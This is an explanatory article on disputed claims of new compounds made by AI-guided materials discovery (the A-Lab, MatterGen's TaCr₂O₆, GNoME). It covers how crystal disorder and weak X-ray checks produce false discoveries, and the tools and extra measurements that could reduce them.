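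The two sides also differ over Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, one of the targets made with human help. The team described the product as pure, but Leeman and colleagues thought the published fit was too poor to show that the compound was present at all. They still accepted that it had probably formed, partly because other chemists had made it before.

### Were the compounds new to science?

The A-Lab's team no longer claims that its compounds were new to science. The corrected supplement by Szymanski and colleagues lists earlier work on the 57 targets. The team had originally reported making 42 of them, including two that needed human help. For 38 of those 42, there are earlier reports of the same or a related compound. Many of those reports describe a disordered version.

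The team found no earlier reports for nine of the 15 targets that never formed. Across all targets, at most 38 of the 44 with earlier reports formed (86%), compared with at most four of the 13 without them (31%).

One possible reason is that the A-Lab did best with chemistry that people had already shown to work. The critics say instead that many of the successes were the known materials. Both could be true, and they are hard to separate because the team's rule on disorder let the A-Lab succeed without producing the predicted order. In many cases, only that order distinguished the target from a known compound.

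Four of the A-Lab's claimed successes, CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄, had no earlier reports. They are the most obvious candidates for new compounds, but the published evidence for them was weak. The critics considered the fits for the last three too poor to support any claim and found no proof that the CaNi(PO₃)₄ sample contained calcium. The A-Lab team itself says that CaNi(PO₃)₄ probably belongs to a known family of phosphates.

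CaFe₂P₂O₉ has the best claim to have been new when the A-Lab made it. The team submitted its paper on 16 May 2023 and says mineralogists published their description of the natural form, crocobelonite, later. Leeman and colleagues do not count the compound as a discovery because the mineral was known by the time Nature published the A-Lab paper, but they found the X-ray evidence for it convincing.

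## Other disputed results and better checks on success

Disordered crystals have also led to disputed results in work that involved no robots. The best-documented case since the A-Lab's concerns MatterGen, a Microsoft AI model that proposes crystal structures. MatterGen does not run experiments or learn from their results, and people made and measured the disputed compound. But self-driving laboratories often take their targets from similar predictions and use the same X-ray method to confirm the products, so they can make the same mistake.

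### MatterGen's proof-of-concept compound

MatterGen works like the diffusion models that generate images. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and gradually adjusts the elements, their positions and the shape of the crystal's repeating unit. Microsoft trained it on about 608,000 structures from the Materials Project and another database, Alexandria. Users can request a material with a particular property. For its experimental test, the MatterGen team requested a bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals (GPa).

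Microsoft's MatterGen model proposed TaCr₂O₆, an oxide in which tantalum and chromium occupy separate positions. In January 2025, the company announced that a group at the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology had made this "novel material". But in the material the group made, the two metals shared their positions at random, and the measured bulk modulus was 169 GPa.

In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (2026), Juelsholt, a chemist at Humboldt University of Berlin, argues that the sample was a known type of oxide. The paper matches it to TaCrO₄, which chemists first reported in 1971 and whose structure another group solved in 1972. Both crystals have the structure of the mineral rutile, with the metals mixed at random. Their published descriptions look different only because they use different orientations for the repeating unit. After a 90° rotation, the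 oxygen positions agree to within the measurement uncertainty, and the unit's dimensions differ by no more than about 0.6%.

The proportions of the metals do differ, with one chromium atom for each tantalum atom in the known compound, TaCrO₄, and two in the predicted one, TaCr₂O₆. Juelsholt refitted Microsoft's published X-ray pattern and obtained Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂, which is closer to the known compound. He also found that 10% of the powder by weight was chromium oxide, compared with 2% in the MatterGen team's analysis.

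The two analyses disagree because peak heights depend both on which metals occupy each position and on how much the atoms vibrate, so a mistake in one can offset a mistake in the other. The MatterGen team's fit included no vibration, which is physically impossible. Juelsholt's fit allowed for vibration and matched the data better, but it needed a correction for the X-ray instrument, and he had to guess which one because the team had not described the instrument. He accepts that his composition could also be wrong and suggests measuring the sample again.

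The total amount of chromium does not settle the question either. If the starting mixture had the target's proportions, about 67% of the metal atoms in the powder should be chromium. The total for the crystal and the impurity together is about 68% in the MatterGen team's analysis and 64% in Juelsholt's, both reasonably close.

Even if the MatterGen team's composition is right, Juelsholt does not consider the compound a discovery. Nobody had reported those exact proportions, but they fall within a known series of tantalum chromium oxides. A new member of such a series could matter if it had unusually good properties, but TaCrO₄'s reported bulk modulus of 181 GPa is closer to the requested 200 GPa than the new sample's 169 GPa.

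This is a strong argument against calling the material novel, but a weaker one against the claim that MatterGen can propose a compound that chemists can make and that has roughly the requested resistance to compression. However, the sample may not have had the proposed composition.

Microsoft does not appear to have published a reply. Juelsholt says he did not contact the MatterGen team before publication. An undated Microsoft web page describes TaCr₂O₆ as "a novel material".

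### How the compound passed a novelty check

The MatterGen team knew about the problem of disorder before publishing. According to the journal's *Peer Review File* (2025), a referee cited Leeman and colleagues' critique of the A-Lab and objected that a structure's absence from a database does not make it novel. In response, the team wrote a program that checks whether two structures could be versions of the same disordered crystal. It uses rules of thumb about which elements can replace one another. The team also added 117,700 disordered structures to the reference collection.

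TaCr₂O₆ still passed as new. Juelsholt found the 1972 structure of TaCrO₄ in the reference collection and three ordered versions of TaCrO₄ in the training data. His title says that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", which is a slight overstatement because the training data contained a close relative of TaCr₂O₆ but not TaCr₂O₆ itself. He suspects that the software failed to recognise the same crystal when its repeating unit was described differently. The different proportions of the metals may also have contributed to the missed match.

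The team tried to make three other predicted compounds and failed. A referee pointed out that chemists had already made one of them, the chromium molybdenum oxide Cr₂MoO₆, at high pressure in 1978. The software had classified it as new because the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of experimentally known structures, did not include it. For two of the four compounds, specialists found earlier relatives or reports that the software had missed.

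### Evidence from other laboratories and databases

There appears to be no documented dispute from 2025 or 2026 about another self-driving laboratory comparable to the dispute about the A-Lab, and no published failure to replicate such a laboratory's results. This is only weak evidence that the results are right, because outside groups seldom check them. Leeman and colleagues could examine the A-Lab's claims because its team had published an X-ray pattern for each compound.

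Companies may release much less. Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, says its approach produced and optimised an experimental cancer therapy at roughly 1% of the cost of the leading effort. Scientific American notes that this is a company case study and that nobody has independently confirmed the result.

Repeating an experiment takes more work than re-analysing its data, and is uncommon even in conventional laboratories. Penn State's *Variations between labs can misinform scientific AI models, team reports* (2026) describes a study in which four American laboratories tested the same catalyst for producing carbon monoxide. One of the researchers called it the first of its kind to measure how much results vary between laboratories in heterogeneous catalysis, where the catalyst is usually a solid and the reactants are liquids or gases. The study did not test self-driving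 laboratories, but it suggests that outsiders probably repeat few of their experiments.

Other chemists have found that compounds predicted to be ordered come out disordered. *From Database to Diffractometer*, a conference abstract by Di Gianluca, Niedel and colleagues at the University of Florida, reports that attempts to make predicted superconductors consistently gave disordered materials. The team then began a wider survey of compounds from three databases, including the Materials Project. Some syntheses succeeded, and the failures often involved competing disordered compounds. The abstract gives no counts, so it does not show how common the problem is.

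Critics have raised similar doubts about GNoME, Google DeepMind's collection of predicted crystals. The Stack quoted two reviewers who examined a sample and said that a large fraction of GNoME's 384,870 compositions have structures already in the ICSD. A known structure can contain a new combination of elements, so the compounds may still be new, but many of them need a careful comparison with earlier work.

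### Why lists of rare discoveries fill up with mistakes

A check that works well for ordinary experiments can perform badly when discoveries are rare. Suppose a laboratory makes 1,000 samples, 20 of which contain a new compound. Its software correctly reports a new compound in 90% of those 20 samples and wrongly reports one in 5% of the other 980.

The software would correctly report 18 new compounds and wrongly report 49, which is 5% of the remaining 980 samples. Only 18 of the 67 reported discoveries, or 27%, would be real. The general formula is:

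share of reported discoveries that are real = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is the share of samples that contain a new compound, *s* is the share of those that the software recognises, and *f* is its false-positive rate. If half of the samples contained a new compound, about 95% of the same software's reports of one would be correct.

This matters for laboratories like the A-Lab, which use one X-ray analysis to decide both whether a powder contains the target and whether the target is new to science. The answer to the first question is often yes, but the answer to the second is probably yes much less often. An error rate that is tolerable for the first question could therefore make most of the yes answers to the second wrong.

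### Keeping several explanations of an X-ray pattern

Some of these false positives can arise when a program reports only its best fit to a pattern, because known compounds may fit almost as well. Dara, the program from the A-Lab's group, addresses this by listing every mixture that fits well.

Dara first collects known crystal structures that contain the sample's elements. It removes duplicates and structures that calculations rate as very unstable. Users can add a predicted structure, which then competes with the known ones. The program gives each candidate a score based on the heights of its peaks:

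score = (matched + wrong height − 0.1 × missing − 0.5 × extra) / total measured

"Matched" peaks appear in both the measured and the calculated pattern at similar heights, while "wrong height" peaks appear in both but differ in height by more than a factor of five. "Missing" peaks appear only in the measurement and "extra" peaks only in the calculation. A missing peak carries a small penalty because another compound in the mixture may explain it. The penalty for an extra peak is five times as large because adding compounds cannot remove it. Fei and colleagues note that extra peaks often mean the real crystal's atoms are ordered differently from those in the reference structure, as in the A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄. Very weak peaks caused by atomic ordering would still have little effect on the score.

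The program then runs a Rietveld refinement on the most promising candidates and builds up mixtures one compound at a time. It stops when another compound would barely improve the fit, or when the mixture has five compounds. If several compounds have nearly identical patterns, Dara continues the search with one of them but reports the whole group. Finally, it keeps every mixture that fits about as well as the best one.

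Fei and colleagues compared Dara with Jade, a widely used commercial program, in two tests. In one, they mixed two or three known powders, so they knew the right answers. In the other, they used A-Lab products whose true contents were uncertain and counted the patterns in which the analysis explained every peak.

| Test | Dara | Jade | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mixtures, two-minute scan | 18 of 20 correct | 16 of 20 correct | Not compared |
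| Known mixtures, eight-minute scan | 20 of 20 correct | 18 of 20 correct | Not compared |
| Reaction products | 15 of 20 fully explained | 7 of 20 fully explained | 16 of 20 fully explained |

Dara's 20 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%, which would be far too high for the illustrative laboratory above. The known mixtures also contained common powders that are well represented in the databases, so they were easier to identify than a new compound would be. The human expert had seen Dara's suggestions, which makes the close agreement on the reaction products less impressive. Even an answer that explains every peak may be wrong.

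Several mixtures can fit the same X-ray pattern almost equally well. Fei and colleagues made a sample in their own laboratory that contained lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen. Dara found four groups of mixtures that fitted its pattern, with mismatches ranging only from 2.20% to 2.33%. All four had the same two main compounds but differed in the third, which could have been silica, a cobalt oxide or silicate, a cobalt aluminium oxide or a sodium cobalt oxide. Each of these candidates had a strong peak at about 36.5°, where the measured pattern also had one. A program that reported only the mixture with the lowest mismatch would have left out the other three groups.

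By July 2025, Dara had analysed 2,453 patterns from the Berkeley group and its collaborators, typically in about 90 seconds each. This use revealed some weaknesses. Dara can suggest metallic lithium or sodium in a powder that has been exposed to air, even though these metals would react with the air. It also depends on its reference structures, and failed to identify a disordered lithium manganese titanium oxide that battery researchers have studied extensively because the ICSD has no structure for it. Fei and colleagues did not design Dara to work out which elements occupy which positions in a crystal, so although it can warn that a known compound fits as well as the target, it cannot settle a dispute about disorder.

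### Predicting disorder before an experiment

A laboratory could avoid some of these disputes by checking whether a target is likely to be disordered before trying to make it. The review *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) describes machine-learning classifiers that learn from experimental crystal structures which combinations of elements tend to mix. When a classifier flags a predicted structure, researchers can treat it with caution, run more detailed calculations that allow for disorder, or recognise it as an ordered version of a known disordered material.

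Another approach uses symmetry. If two metals share their positions at random, all those positions are equivalent on average. Giving each metal its own positions removes some of that symmetry, so a program can take a predicted ordered structure, work out which more symmetrical crystals it could have come from, and look for them among known disordered compounds.

*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) applied this method to samples of computed structures and found a known disordered parent for 3.75% of those from a combined Alexandria and Materials Project dataset and 0.73% of those from GNoME. These figures are lower bounds, because the method can find only parents that have already been reported. The paper also cites predictive studies suggesting that most GNoME structures are prone to disorder. A match is therefore a useful warning, but the lack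 of one is only weak evidence that a structure is ordered.

Models that predict whether chemists can make a compound do not necessarily solve the problem. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) describes a model that selects promising structures from GNoME, but acknowledges that the model cannot handle compounds in which elements replace one another at random. Such a model might recommend an ordered structure for a compound that turns out to be disordered when it is made.

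*Dis-GEN* (2025) takes a more direct approach, with a generative model that was trained on experimental structures in the ICSD and allows several elements to share a position. A laboratory that used disordered targets like these could compare its samples with the kind of crystal likely to form, but it would still have to check that the crystal was new. There appears to be no published test of whether any of these methods reduces false successes in a self-driving laboratory.

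### Additional measurements and repeated experiments

Elemental analysis can distinguish between some explanations that fit an X-ray pattern equally well. Measuring the elements in individual grains could help settle the composition of the MatterGen sample and of doubtful A-Lab products such as CaNi(PO₃)₄. It could not have shown whether the metals in Mg₃NiO₄ were ordered, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions.

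Fei and colleagues recommend this kind of measurement when Dara finds several good answers, and designed the program to eventually work with it. They do not report an accuracy figure for the combination.

A second measurement helps only if it can distinguish between competing explanations. During peer review of the MatterGen paper, a referee objected that TaCr₂O₆ seemed to require tantalum with an unstable charge of 6+. In response, the team used X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy, which measures the energies of electrons knocked out of a sample's surface and so indicates the charges of its atoms. They found tantalum with a charge of 5+ and chromium with charges of 3+ and 4+, which would balance the formula if the chromium were split equally between the two.

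But that result also fits Juelsholt's composition, in which the charges would balance if about a quarter of the chromium were 4+. The presence of both forms of chromium therefore cannot show which composition is right. Their relative amounts might show it, although the chromium oxide impurity would complicate the calculation and the surface may differ from the rest of the grain.

In 2024, the University of Liverpool described in Nature a newer self-driving laboratory that used additional measurements to decide which reactions to continue. Mobile robots carried samples from a synthesis machine to two instruments. One combined liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry, and the other used nuclear magnetic resonance, which can reveal structural differences that a mass measurement misses. Software made these decisions using the results from both instruments, and the laboratory repeated promising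 reactions before building on them.

In the illustrative laboratory, a second check could raise the share of reported discoveries that are real from 27% to about 87%. This assumes that the second check has the error rates assumed for the first and that its mistakes are completely independent. About 16 of the 18 real discoveries would pass it, but only two or three of the 49 false ones would.

The benefit is much smaller if both checks tend to make the same mistakes. If the second check automatically repeated half of the first one's false positives, about 26 false positives would remain, and fewer than 40% of the reported discoveries would be real. Two programs that analyse the same X-ray pattern with the same reference structures could easily share mistakes.

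Repeating a reaction can expose a contaminated vial, a swapped sample or a lucky result. But if a laboratory mistakes a known disordered oxide for a new compound, the same oxide will probably form again and the same analysis will misidentify it again.
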